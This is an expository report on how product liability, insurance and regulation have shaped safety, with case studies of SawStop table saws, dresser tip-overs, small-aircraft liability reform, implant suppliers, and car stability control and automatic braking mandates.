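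The US safety standard for lighters took effect on July 12, 1994. Smith, Greene and Singh (2002), in *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard*, compared fires that children started with lighters before and after that date. The share started by children under five fell from 71 to 48 percent. Older children served as a comparison group, because the new lighters were not designed to stop them. After adjusting for changes in population, the researchers estimated that the standard cut fires started by the younger group by 58 percent relative to the older one. A general decline in smoking or in house fires would not easily explain this relative drop, since it should have affected both age groups. The researchers calculated that the standard prevented about 100 deaths in 1998, the number the CPSC had predicted.

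### The table saw that stops

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer and amateur woodworker in Oregon, invented a table saw that stops when it touches skin. The saw sends a weak electrical signal through the blade. When a person touches the blade, their body absorbs part of the signal. A sensor detects the change and releases a spring that jams a block of aluminum into the teeth. The blade stops within a few thousandths of a second, usually leaving a small cut. The brake can also go off when the blade touches metal or very wet wood, and the owner must then replace the brake cartridge and usually the blade.

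Gass and three colleagues formed SawStop and tried to license the invention to the big toolmakers. One executive told him that the marketing staff said "safety doesn't sell," according to Salon's *Power tool industry too powerful to regulate?* (2013). Car companies had drawn the same conclusion from Ford's 1956 sales. Ryobi came closest to a deal. In January 2002 it sent SawStop a signed agreement to pay 3 percent of each saw's wholesale price, and up to 8 percent if the technology spread widely. Gass returned the contract so that Ryobi could correct a small error, and never got it back. One Ryobi lawyer later said the company had lost interest during a corporate acquisition, while another said SawStop had asked for too much.

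Manufacturers also worried about liability. In an April 2002 memo, Bosch staff warned that a competing technology that nearly eliminated amputations would create "a new and significant liability concern." David Peot, a former Ryobi executive, testified that if one company improved its product, companies that didn't could be at a disadvantage in lawsuits. A company that adopted the brake would protect its own customers but also help people injured by saws without it to prove that a safer design was feasible. Manufacturers therefore had a shared interest in keeping the device off the market.

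SawStop alleged that the companies had acted on that interest by agreeing to boycott its technology. Justia's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015) summarizes the first appeal, in which the judges rejected a claim that the companies had manipulated safety standards but let the boycott claim proceed. In 2018 an opinion by Judge Agee ended the suit on the ground that SawStop had filed it too late, so the courts never decided whether there had been a boycott.

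SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004. Rivals say it then became the obstacle to licensing. Stanley Black & Decker told regulators that SawStop had refused licenses to Stanley, Bosch and Ryobi in 2009 for fear of losing sales, according to ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*. Stanley also said that SawStop had been turning down a smaller manufacturer, Grizzly, since 2002. The allegation about 2009 is compatible with Gass's account of the early negotiations, because by 2009 SawStop had sales of its own saws to protect.

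### *Osorio v. One World Technologies*

Carlos Osorio was installing floors near Boston in 2005 when his hand slid into the blade of a $179 Ryobi saw. He needed five operations, and his medical bills exceeded $384,000. Osorio had not been using the blade guard, and until then this would probably have lost him the case. But Gass testified that a skin-sensing brake would almost certainly have prevented the serious injury, and in 2010 a jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million. The jury found him 35 percent at fault, but this did not reduce the award because it also found that Ryobi had breached its implied warranty that the saw was fit for ordinary use.

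Ryobi appealed, arguing that the brake would turn a cheap, light saw into a different product and that Osorio was really attacking every saw of that kind. Writing for the appeals court in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.*, Torruella (2011) rejected both arguments. The jury had heard hours of evidence about the cost and weight of the safer design and was entitled to balance them against the danger. Under Massachusetts law, Osorio did not have to show that manufacturers were already selling the alternative.

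By 2013 injured users had filed about 150 suits over saws that lacked the technology. Manufacturers had settled about 70, and two besides Osorio's had gone to trial. One jury deadlocked, and the case then settled. The other jury found for Ryobi, whose lawyers portrayed the suits as a scheme by Gass and the plaintiffs' lawyers to force the industry to adopt SawStop.

Emergency rooms were treating about 30,000 table saw injuries a year, so the 150 suits filed over several years amounted to half of one percent of a single year's injuries. The CPSC estimated in 2011 that table saw injuries cost society $2.36 billion a year, including pain and suffering, or roughly $4,700 for each of the approximately 500,000 saws sold annually. The industry called the estimate exaggerated, but even a fifth of the per-saw figure would exceed the $285 to $700 that the agency later expected the brake to add to the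 price of a small saw. Gass argued that manufacturers would have adopted the technology within months if they had been paying for the injuries.

Some employers did pay part of the cost of saw injuries. Gerald Wheeler, who ran a wood shop in Arkansas, saw his workers' compensation premiums double after saws maimed two employees. He tried to order two SawStop saws in 2002, before any were for sale. Hobbyists get no such incentive from their premiums, because health insurers do not ask what kind of saw they own.

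### The patents and the federal rule

SawStop petitioned the CPSC for a mandate in 2003. The commissioners voted 2–1 in July 2006 to start work on a rule, but the chairman resigned within days and the remaining two deadlocked. In 2011 a new group of commissioners voted unanimously to start the work. The CPSC proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). A saw would pass if its blade cut no more than 3.5 millimeters into an artificial finger approaching at one meter per second.

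The table saw industry preferred its voluntary standard, published by UL, which had required better blade guards since 2010. In 2015 and 2016 UL proposed requiring technology that limits the injury when a hand reaches the blade, but both proposals failed in ballots. A 2017 CPSC study suggested that the new guards were much safer than the old ones. Yet emergency rooms treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no statistically significant trend in the number of injuries or in the rate per saw. Many users removed the new guards, as they had the old ones.

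The CPSC estimated that its rule would prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, with net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. It assumed the technology would be 90 percent effective, partly because SawStop had reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury. The company had earlier acknowledged two amputations, but the agency found that benefits would still far exceed costs if the technology were only 70 percent effective. The cheapest saws would more than double in price, to $400 or more. Most commenters on the 2017 proposal opposed it, including some SawStop owners who thought other woodworkers should be free to buy a cheaper saw.

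The most serious objection to the proposed rule concerned patents. Bosch had developed a rival saw, the REAXX, that pulled the blade below the table. In CPSC tests it cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimeters into the artificial finger, about the same as SawStop. But a judge at the U.S. International Trade Commission found that the REAXX infringed two SawStop patents, and in 2017 the commission barred Bosch from importing it. The rule did not name a device, but manufacturers might have had few lawful ways to meet it.

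In February 2024 SawStop promised to give the public one patent once a proposed table saw safety rule took effect, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024). Three months later it sued Felder, which had developed another system for detecting a hand near the blade. Commissioners Feldman and Dziak (2024), who opposed the rule, pointed out in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* that SawStop had more than 100 patents and argued that it meant to act as a gatekeeper. When the agency revised its proposal in 2023, a commissioner who supported the rule argued in CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits* that the estimate of benefits assumed that companies would struggle to get patent licenses.

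In 2025 the President removed three CPSC commissioners. A court reinstated them, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"*. Feldman, by then acting chairman, announced in August that the agency would drop the table saw rule. The Federal Register (2025) published the withdrawal on September 29, and any future attempt would have to start with a new proposal. The CPSC says the withdrawal prevented a monopoly. The National Consumers League, which had campaigned for the rule, opposed the rollback and said table saws cause about 4,000 amputations a year, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*.

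### Families and furniture tip-overs

The National Consumers League arranged for injured saw users to meet the commissioners before the 2011 vote. Their testimony may have contributed to the unanimous result, but it was not enough to get the rule adopted over the next 14 years. Parents whose children had died under falling furniture achieved more.

A child can pull a dresser over by opening several drawers and climbing on them. CPSC staff counted 199 children's deaths involving dressers and similar furniture between 2000 and early 2022. A voluntary stability standard had existed since 2000, but some manufacturers, including IKEA, sold dressers that did not meet it. In 2016 IKEA recalled about 29 million dressers and agreed to pay $50 million to three families. In the settlement, it also promised that all dressers it sold in the United States would meet the voluntary standard. In 2020 it agreed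 to pay $46 million to the parents of a boy who had died under a recalled dresser. The lawsuits changed IKEA's products and generated publicity, but they did not bind its competitors.

In 2018 bereaved parents formed Parents Against Tip-Overs, which lobbied Congress and the CPSC for a mandatory standard and worked on the industry's technical standard. In December 2022 Congress passed the STURDY Act, which required tests that reflect how children use dressers, with several loaded drawers open, a carpet underneath and the weight of a climbing child. Manufacturers and parents' groups agreed on a revised voluntary standard, and the CPSC made it mandatory for dressers manufactured from September 2023.

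The parents had some advantages over the saw users. Nobody could plausibly blame a toddler for carelessness, and manufacturers could make a dresser more stable without a license from a competitor. Furniture companies eventually supported a federal standard, while most toolmakers opposed the one for saws. It is too early to measure how many deaths the furniture rule has prevented, because millions of older dressers are still in use.

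## Natural experiments with changes in liability and insurance law

Some changes in liability law have applied only to certain products or states. Researchers can treat these changes as natural experiments and estimate their effects by comparing the affected products or states with the others. They usually check first that the two groups were following similar trends before the change.

The conclusions a study can support also depend on who could respond to the change in law. If the law changed long after a product left the factory, the manufacturer could no longer redesign it, so any effect on accidents probably came from changes in someone else's behavior.

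### Small aircraft after 1994

Small planes last for decades, and before 1994 injured people could sue a manufacturer over any plane it had ever built. Cessna had to defend at least one suit over a 47-year-old plane. Rodriguez (2005), in *Tort Reform & GARA*, reports that the industry's product liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1992. Annual sales of private and business aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed the decline on lawsuits, while trial lawyers and consumer advocates blamed recessions, a shrinking number of pilots and a glut of planes built in the late 1970s.

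Congress sided with the manufacturers and passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994. The Act bars most suits against the manufacturer once an aircraft is 18 years old. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not flying scheduled passenger services. A new 18-year period applies to each replacement part. People on the ground and patients on medical flights can still sue, and so can anyone else if the manufacturer hid required safety information from the FAA. After a 1976 helicopter crashed in 1998, a California court let a suit against Bell Helicopter go ahead because the company had not told the FAA about at least five military crashes involving the same part.

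Pilots were the most likely to lose from the Act, yet their association told Congress that 92 percent of them supported it. They hoped for cheaper planes and newer equipment.

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used the Act to test whether owners and pilots take more care when they can no longer sue. A plane's probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent when the manufacturer's liability ended, according to their published estimate, which Tabarrok gives in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* on Marginal Revolution.

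Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper describes the method and gives a slightly lower estimate, about 11 percent. They linked the FAA's register of aircraft to accident records for 1982 to 2003 and drew a sample of 20,000 planes from more than 210,000. Because accidents are rare, they filled half the sample with planes that had been in at least one, compared with 13 percent of the whole fleet, and weighted the results to correct for this. They compared planes older and younger than 18 years, before and after the Act, adjusting for model, year of manufacture, calendar year, type of owner and the gradual effect of age.

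The average plane in the sample had about a 0.74 percent chance of an accident each year, and losing the right to sue reduced this to about 0.66 percent. To check this result, Helland and Tabarrok looked only at planes that turned 18 after the Act passed, and again found a drop of between 11 and 12 percent. They found no drop when they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the Act in 1987. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a drop of about 15 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

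Owners seem to have reduced accidents partly by flying less. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5 percent. The share of flying hours at night, when crashes are more often fatal, fell by two-thirds from an average of 13 percent. Total hours per plane may also have fallen, but the data were too coarse to be sure. The main result measures accidents per plane, not per hour flown, so it counts reduced flying as a safety improvement.

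Evidence about other precautions comes from accident reports, in which careful pilots are less likely to appear. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed only on the weather, reasoning that these affect careful and careless pilots more evenly. After losing the right to sue, people in these accidents were more likely to have worn seat belts and filed a flight plan, and their planes were 14.5 percent more likely to have been inspected within the past year.

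Some of the details are less convincing than the main result. The figures for night flying cover only two years after the Act, and a two-thirds drop is surprisingly large. The working paper found a clear fall only in minor accidents, which were 12 percent of the total, and this implied that minor accidents had almost disappeared. The paper considers that implausible and gives the finding little weight. In the published version, serious accidents that did not involve mechanical failure also fell. The working paper's estimate that the Act prevented about 58 deaths a year assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as other accidents, so it is less reliable than the estimate for accidents overall.

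The study isolates the care that owners and pilots take, because manufacturers had settled the design of each plane long before it turned 18. That makes it good evidence of moral hazard among people who could expect compensation from a manufacturer, but it does not test whether the fear of lawsuits leads manufacturers to design safer planes. Liability could have made designs safer in the 1970s and made the people flying those planes less careful in the 1990s. Helland and Tabarrok also caution that pilots have more safety information than most consumers and work under stricter regulation, so buyers of other products might not respond in the same way.

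### Old planes and unsold equipment

Liability can also affect safety by raising the price of new products, so that people keep using old ones. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that the aging of the small-plane fleet raised its accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. They attribute the aging to liability costs, which rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986 and, they argue, cut sales of new planes by 90 percent. Higher prices also led more people to build their own planes, which crash more often. Attributing the extra accidents to liability assumes that liability caused the collapse in sales. If recessions and an earlier glut of planes caused half of it, liability's share of the extra accidents would be much smaller.

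The ignition company Unison Industries is a more direct example of a company holding back an improvement. By 1985 it was working on an electronic ignition for small planes that would have improved engine performance and reduced maintenance. An executive later told a Senate subcommittee that Unison had shelved it, partly because a better system would cast doubt on the older ones it had already sold. Bosch's staff had a similar worry about table saws, though the better product there was a competitor's. The executive had an interest in defending the 1994 Act, but after it passed, Unison did spend $3 million developing electronic ignitions and brought them to market.

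Sales of new planes recovered to about 3,000 a year by 2001, and Cessna opened a new factory. It is uncertain how much of the recovery was due to the Act, because the economy was also growing for most of those years and there was no comparable group of planes that the Act didn't cover.

### State limits on lawsuits and accidental deaths

From the mid-1980s, many American states passed tort reforms, statutes that make it harder to sue or limit what a winner can collect. Because states acted in different years, researchers can compare death rates in states with and without each reform. Rubin and Shepherd (2007) did this for 1981 to 2000 in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*. They left out road deaths and adjusted for income, unemployment, alcohol consumption, hospital beds and the makeup of the population.

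Rubin and Shepherd expected liability reforms to have two opposing effects. Companies that face smaller damages have less reason to be careful. But lower liability costs can make medicines and safety equipment cheaper and keep more emergency doctors in a state, and people who expect less compensation may take more care. Rubin and Shepherd estimated that the reforms, taken together, were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths over the study period. They could not tell from their data which of the possible reasons explained the difference.

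The table gives their main estimates, and a version that allows each state's death rate to follow its own trend.

| Reform | Change in accidental deaths, main estimate | With separate state trends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | −3.5% | −2.2% |
| Cap on punitive damages | −0.5% | −0.4% |
| Stronger proof required for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% |
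| Limits on interest owed before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Damages reduced by the victim's insurance payments | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Jury may hear about those insurance payments | +2.4% | −1.2% |
| Limits on making one defendant pay for all | +2.1% | −1.4% |

Most of the apparent benefits shrink or vanish in the right-hand column. The effect of limiting product liability, the reform that matters most for safety features, drops to about zero. Only the rise in deaths when courts subtract a victim's insurance payments from the damages remains significant at the 5 percent level. That reform can leave an injurer paying nothing, so deterrence theory would predict the rise. Allowing for separate trends can hide a real effect that builds up slowly, so the other reforms may still have had an effect, but the results in the right-hand column make 24,000 a poor estimate to rely on.

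States might pass reforms for reasons connected with their death rates, so as another check Rubin and Shepherd predicted each reform from the number of lawyers in a state and the Republican share of its legislature. The results imply that limiting interest on damages cut accidental deaths by more than half, and that subtracting insurance payments from damages more than doubled them. Neither effect is believable. The number of lawyers and party control probably affect safety in other ways too, which would make them unsuitable for this check.

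The consumer group Public Citizen called an early version of the paper "junk science" in *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005). That is too harsh, because the paper published the checks that weaken its result, but the critics had reason to doubt the headline figure.

In *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths*, the same two economists found the opposite overall result for road deaths, linking the reforms of 1980 to 2000 to about 7,500 additional deaths (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006). Requiring stronger proof for punitive damages was associated with fewer deaths off the road but more on it, and subtracting insurance payments from damages awards showed the reverse pattern. Some of these differences may be real, since drivers and drug companies face different incentives, but the method could also be picking up other differences between states.

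Researchers also disagree about the effect of limiting joint and several liability, the rule that lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of several wrongdoers. Rubin and Shepherd's main estimate was that deaths rose slightly after states limited the rule, but the estimate was too uncertain to count as an effect. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that deaths fell. They suggest that potential injurers became more careful, perhaps because they could no longer count on a richer defendant to pay their share. This would support the view that liability deters carelessness, even though the reform limited what victims could collect from each defendant.

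### Implant makers lose their suppliers

Medical implants provide the clearest evidence that liability can discourage new products. In the 1980s, Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States. The joints began to break up inside patients, and the resulting lawsuits bankrupted Vitek in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each device and earned a few thousand dollars in total from it. DuPont faced 651 suits and won every one that went to trial, but defending them took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

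DuPont stopped selling materials for all permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. In one industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Makers of heart valves and pacemakers used some of the same materials as makers of jaw joints, so they lost suppliers because of another company's product.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect of liability risk on innovation by counting patents. They sorted about 47,000 American medical-device patents from 1985 to 1995 into narrow technical categories and compared categories made up mostly of implants with the rest. They excluded jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products might themselves have discouraged research. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards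 implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. Applications to sell new implants in the highest-risk class also fell by about half relative to applications for other devices.

Galasso and Luo found that patents by American implant companies fell even relative to those of foreign companies, which suggests that the loss of suppliers was a large part of the cause. Foreign companies sold to the same American patients under the same liability law, so patients' fear of implants or makers' fear of being sued would have affected them too, but they could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. The suppliers' own research on plastics did not decline noticeably, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

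In 1998 Congress exempted companies that only supply materials for implants from most of this liability. Implant patenting recovered over the next four to five years. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at no less than $4.1 billion a year. They did not subtract the injuries that failed devices would have caused, so the figure does not measure the net harm from liability. Patent counts also do not measure how many of the missing implants would have been safer than the old ones.

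Courts sometimes hold a wealthier company liable when the company that caused the harm can't pay damages. In this case, the attempt alone drove the wealthier company out of the market, even though it won in court. Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in artificial intelligence and robotics, where harms are hard to predict and many of the companies developing products are small and could go bankrupt.

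### Liability and research on safety

Other evidence suggests that liability encourages research. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. According to Galasso and Luo's summary, companies that spent more on product liability insurance also tended to do more research and development for their size. Viscusi and Moore argued that lawsuits give a company a reason to invent safer designs, but also a reason to avoid new products altogether. Their data covered different companies at one time, not the same companies before and after a change in the law. Companies with complicated new products may need both more research and more insurance, which would produce the same pattern even if liability had no effect.

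A 2017 study by Galasso and Luo found that patents on medical devices fell significantly when states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who fear lawsuits may be more willing to pay for devices that prevent injuries, so protecting them from lawsuits can reduce demand for safer equipment.

Companies can also redirect their research without any change in the law. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The *New York Times* then published more than 20 articles on medical radiation. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents on controlling or shielding radiation with patents on other features of the same kinds of machine. After 2010 the safety patents rose by about 110 percent relative to the others.

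That estimate rests on only eight patent categories and 234 patents. Part of the gap could have come from companies moving researchers away from other scanner features. Galasso and Luo found a rise of between 36 and 87 percent when they compared the safety patents with patents on other kinds of medical device. Applications to sell new radiation scanners also increased by about 30 percent relative to other devices, and hospitals replaced their scanners sooner. Some of the new features were simple, such as an alert when the dose was too high. Others built up the image differently, which allowed much lower doses but was slower and gave poorer pictures.

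Galasso and Luo attribute the change to buyers, who became willing to pay more for safety. Their evidence fits that explanation, but publicity also led the FDA to investigate the scanners, Congress to hold a hearing, and the industry association to write new standards. The study therefore cannot show how much consumer pressure would have achieved without the threat of regulation. It counts inventions and products, so it also cannot show whether overdoses became less common.

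Lawsuits can slow the launch of new products without reducing research. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits against leading device companies with the products those companies introduced. Both defendants and their competitors launched fewer new products of the device types at issue. Launches of other devices did not fall, and neither did patenting. Device types with many lawsuits may also have technical problems, which could explain some of the decline.

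### Car insurance and road deaths

States have also changed the law on car insurance. When a state makes insurance compulsory, deaths should rise if insured drivers become less careful, but stay level or fall if insurers price risk well enough to offset this. A 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia examined insurance, liability laws and traffic deaths. Rubin and Shepherd cite it as a reason for leaving road deaths out of their main analysis, because no-fault laws affect those deaths too. Under a no-fault law, each driver's own insurer pays for injuries, and the right to sue the other driver is limited.

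In their paper on road deaths, Rubin and Shepherd report that earlier research found that more car insurance leads to more deaths. This is what moral hazard would predict, and it counts against the idea that ordinary car insurance makes drivers safer overall. The main weakness of such research is that states often change several road laws, including speed limits, at around the same time. Counting deaths also leaves out a major reason lawmakers make insurance compulsory, which is to ensure that injured people get paid.

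Ordinary car insurers see a driver's claims but know little about how the person drives. A policy that records speed and braking would be a fairer test of regulation by insurance, because the insurer could reward care directly. But careful drivers have the most to gain from signing up, so a lower crash rate among monitored drivers would not by itself show that monitoring changed how anyone drives. A convincing study would have to assign monitoring at random or compare the same drivers before and after monitoring began.

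### Conflicting results and untested questions

The better studies all find that liability changes behavior, though often that of someone other than the manufacturer. For example, plane owners became more careful when they could no longer sue the manufacturer, and liability led plastics suppliers to stop selling to implant makers.

Studies of how liability affects innovation have conflicting results, which may be because companies differ in how much they earn from a product and whether they control its design. DuPont earned almost nothing from each jaw implant and had no control over its design, so leaving the market was the cheapest way to protect itself. A manufacturer that designs its own product and earns a good profit from it has more reason to make the product safer. If this is right, liability should encourage safety most when it falls on whoever controls the design. The evidence fits,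 but it comes from only a few industries, most of them medical.

None of these studies tests whether a particular safety feature, such as a blade guard or an airbag, spread faster where manufacturers faced more liability. Comparing states is a poor way to find out, because manufacturers design for the whole country. In product cases involving more than one state, courts applied the law of a state connected with the injured person about three-quarters of the time, according to figures in Rubin and Shepherd. Limits on lawsuits in a manufacturer's home state therefore give it little protection elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell disagree with Goldberg and Zipursky about how much safety product liability adds to new designs, and the amount remains unmeasured.

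The studies that measure harm count only plane accidents and accidental deaths, which officials record soon after they happen. Neither count would have risen if a change in the law had led companies to expose people to more of a slow-acting carcinogen, or to cheat millions of customers out of a few dollars each.

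## Adoption figures for stability control and automatic braking

Two car technologies have good enough adoption figures to estimate how much a mandate added to an existing trend. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent crash and the driver has not reacted.

### What the stability control rule added

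Congress ordered a rule on stability control in 2005, and NHTSA finished it in April 2007, seven months after proposing it. Manufacturers had put stability control in 29 percent of model-year 2006 light vehicles and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011. The rule required it in 55 percent of light vehicles in model year 2009, 75 percent in 2010, 95 percent in 2011 and essentially all from 2012.

NHTSA expected stability control in every light vehicle to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year. It attributed 1,547 to 2,534 of these to the rule, apparently because the rule would raise adoption from 71 to 100 percent. Mashaw and Harfst object that the rule would save that many lives every year only if manufacturers would otherwise have stopped at 71 percent forever. Ford had already announced that it would put the device in all its vehicles. Meeting the rule cost an average of $58 per vehicle, and a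 company that left out stability control when nearly all its competitors sold it would have risked design-defect suits. Extending the trend, Mashaw and Harfst estimate that the industry would have reached full adoption without a rule between 2012 and 2015.

The table shows a simple version of this estimate, which assumes that adoption would have risen at a constant pace from 29 percent in 2006 to 71 percent in 2011 and continued at that pace afterward.

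| Model year | Share on trend, without a rule | Share the rule required | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 54% | 55% | 1 point |
| 2010 | 63% | 75% | 12 points |
| 2011 | 71% | 95% | 24 points |
| 2012 | 79% | 100% | 21 points |
| 2013 | 88% | 100% | 12 points |
| 2014 | 96% | 100% | 4 points |
| 2015 | 100% | 100% | None |

The differences add up to 74 percent of one year's new vehicles. If all of one year's new vehicles have the device, they prevent about as many deaths over their lifetimes as a fully equipped fleet prevents in a year. On these assumptions, the rule saved roughly 4,000 to 7,000 lives in total, a large benefit for a cheap device. Under NHTSA's method, the estimate reaches the same total in less than three years and continues to grow.

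The straight line could be too low or too high. NHTSA tightened its timetable after seeing six manufacturers' production plans, so the industry may have been ahead of the line, and the rule may have added less than the line suggests. But manufacturers reported those plans after Congress had ordered a rule, so the coming mandate may account for some of the 71 percent. Mashaw and Harfst could not settle the matter because NHTSA treats the plans as trade secrets.

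### Rules that follow industry practice

Mashaw and Harfst found a similar pattern in all eight major safety rules that NHTSA issued between 2003 and 2013. Each rule mostly required technology that manufacturers were already installing, had promised to install or could easily add. The White House budget office reported that the eight rules produced benefits of $11 billion to $19 billion a year, more than half from stability control. Mashaw and Harfst think these figures are grossly inflated, because NHTSA does not try to predict what manufacturers would have done voluntarily unless it has direct evidence.

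Side airbags are another example. In December 2003, the manufacturers' trade association and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, announced a voluntary agreement on protection in front and side crashes. The companies promised that all their vehicles would meet the agreement's side-impact criteria by September 2009. NHTSA proposed its own side-impact rule six months after the announcement. The final rule went further than the agreement by covering the front passenger as well as the driver, and the chest and abdomen as well as the head. But in 2002, before the agreement, 38 percent of cars already had side airbags that protected the chest.

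After its early defeats in court, NHTSA had good reason to write rules that manufacturers would not challenge. About 98 percent of existing stability control systems already met the technical requirements of the 2007 rule, so few companies had a motive to sue.

Such rules can still help people who buy cheaper cars, because manufacturers tend to introduce safety features on luxury models and add them to less expensive ones slowly. A research group affiliated with IIHS estimated that a mandate could make a crash-avoidance feature spread among cars on the road as much as six years sooner. For forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to a likely crash, IIHS estimated a gain of 15 years. Either gain would matter, because the average American car or light truck was more than 11 years old by 2014.

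The history of antilock brakes on heavy trucks also suggests that adoption does not always continue without a mandate. In 1978 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that in practice required them. One American manufacturer's output fell from about 180,000 antilock units a year to about 500 by 1984. The early systems had reliability problems, which probably discouraged buyers too, but most of the demand had evidently come from the rule. Manufacturers in Europe and Australia kept improving the technology, and NHTSA required it again in 1995.

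A rule can also set a minimum quality, which adoption figures may not capture. In 2002 NHTSA let manufacturers choose between two kinds of tire-pressure warning for the first three years. The cheaper kind would detect only about half of underinflation cases and save an estimated 79 lives a year, compared with 124 for the better kind. Consumer groups and tire makers sued, and a court struck down the cheaper option. Both kinds would have counted equally in a figure for cars with tire-pressure warnings.

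Mashaw and Harfst still see a use for mandates. They think NHTSA's rules achieved little because the agency issued them late and required little, and they want it to mandate a feature before half of new cars have it. They also doubt that buyers will ever demand some useful devices, such as one that disables a driver's phone while the car is moving.

### Crash ratings and the insurers' institute

Crash ratings let buyers compare cars that all meet the legal minimum. NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program crashes new cars with dummies inside, measures the forces on the dummies and awards up to five stars. It also lists the recommended safety technologies each car has. IIHS runs its own crash and braking tests and gives the best cars its Top Safety Pick awards. Insurers share the cost of IIHS's research, as fire insurers did with Underwriters Laboratories.

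Neither program can keep a car off the market. Their influence depends on buyers who consult the ratings and manufacturers that want to advertise them. But IIHS can make its tests harder without federal rulemaking. By 2023 it required good pedestrian detection at night for its highest award, Top Safety Pick+.

Ratings seem to bring a feature to most new cars but not all. NHTSA began rating automatic braking in model year 2018, and about 65 percent of 2022 vehicles met its test for avoiding a vehicle ahead. In its 2024 rule on automatic braking, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA also reports that only about 70 percent of vehicles had stability control or rear cameras while those features were in the ratings program. It argues that only regulation can close the gap. The stability control figure only weakly supports this,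 because adoption was still rising when the mandate began.

Carmakers can improve automatic braking quickly when a test becomes harder. IIHS began using a higher-speed test in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 70 kilometers per hour (43 mph). According to NHTSA (2024), 10 percent of 2023 models avoided the target in every run, compared with 56 percent of 2024 models. The IIHS test is a more likely cause of this improvement than the federal rule, which was not final until May 2024, when many 2024 models were already on sale. However, manufacturers had known since 2021 that a rule was coming.

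Manufacturers care enough about star ratings to lobby over them. In September 2025, NHTSA delayed tougher rating criteria by a year at the industry's request (Shepardson, *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*). The manufacturers' trade group had complained that very few vehicles would earn the top ratings under the original schedule.

### The voluntary commitment on automatic braking

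In March 2016, NHTSA and IIHS announced that 20 manufacturers, with more than 99 percent of the American market, had promised to make automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard on nearly all light vehicles by September 2022. A system only had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both tests (IIHS, 2016). NHTSA estimated that the promise would make AEB standard three years sooner than a rule could.

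Insurers helped arrange this agreement through IIHS before many of them had adjusted their premiums. The chairman of the institute's board, who also ran American Family Insurance, said wide use of AEB would show its effect on insurance losses, so that more insurers could consider discounts. The agreement is better evidence that insurers can organize an industry than that their premiums persuade drivers to buy safer cars.

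Each manufacturer reported its progress every year. Ten had passed 95 percent by August 2020, while five were still below half, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Chrysler vehicles, went from 43 percent in 2021 to more than 95 percent in 2022, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). In the final year, General Motors rose from 73 to 98 percent and Porsche from 70 to 96. All 20 companies met the target for the production year ending in August 2023, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

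The ten early companies probably had other reasons to add AEB, since they finished about two years ahead of the deadline. The late jumps look more like a response to the promise. Manufacturers had until the production year beginning in September 2025 to include vehicles weighing 8,500 to 10,000 pounds. In 2023, General Motors had AEB on only 6 percent of these heavier vehicles, compared with 98 percent of its lighter ones. Buyers of large pickups and vans may also care less about AEB, but Ford had equipped 78 percent of its heavier vehicles, and Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had equipped all of theirs.

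The 2016 commitment did not cover pedestrian braking or lane departure warning, but both were also on more than 90 percent of vehicles by model year 2023, according to a report announced on Business Wire. Pedestrian braking can use the same cameras and radar as ordinary AEB, so it was fairly cheap to add, and IIHS had included it in its award criteria. The commitment therefore probably brought AEB to the slowest manufacturers a few years sooner, and the others might well have adopted it anyway.

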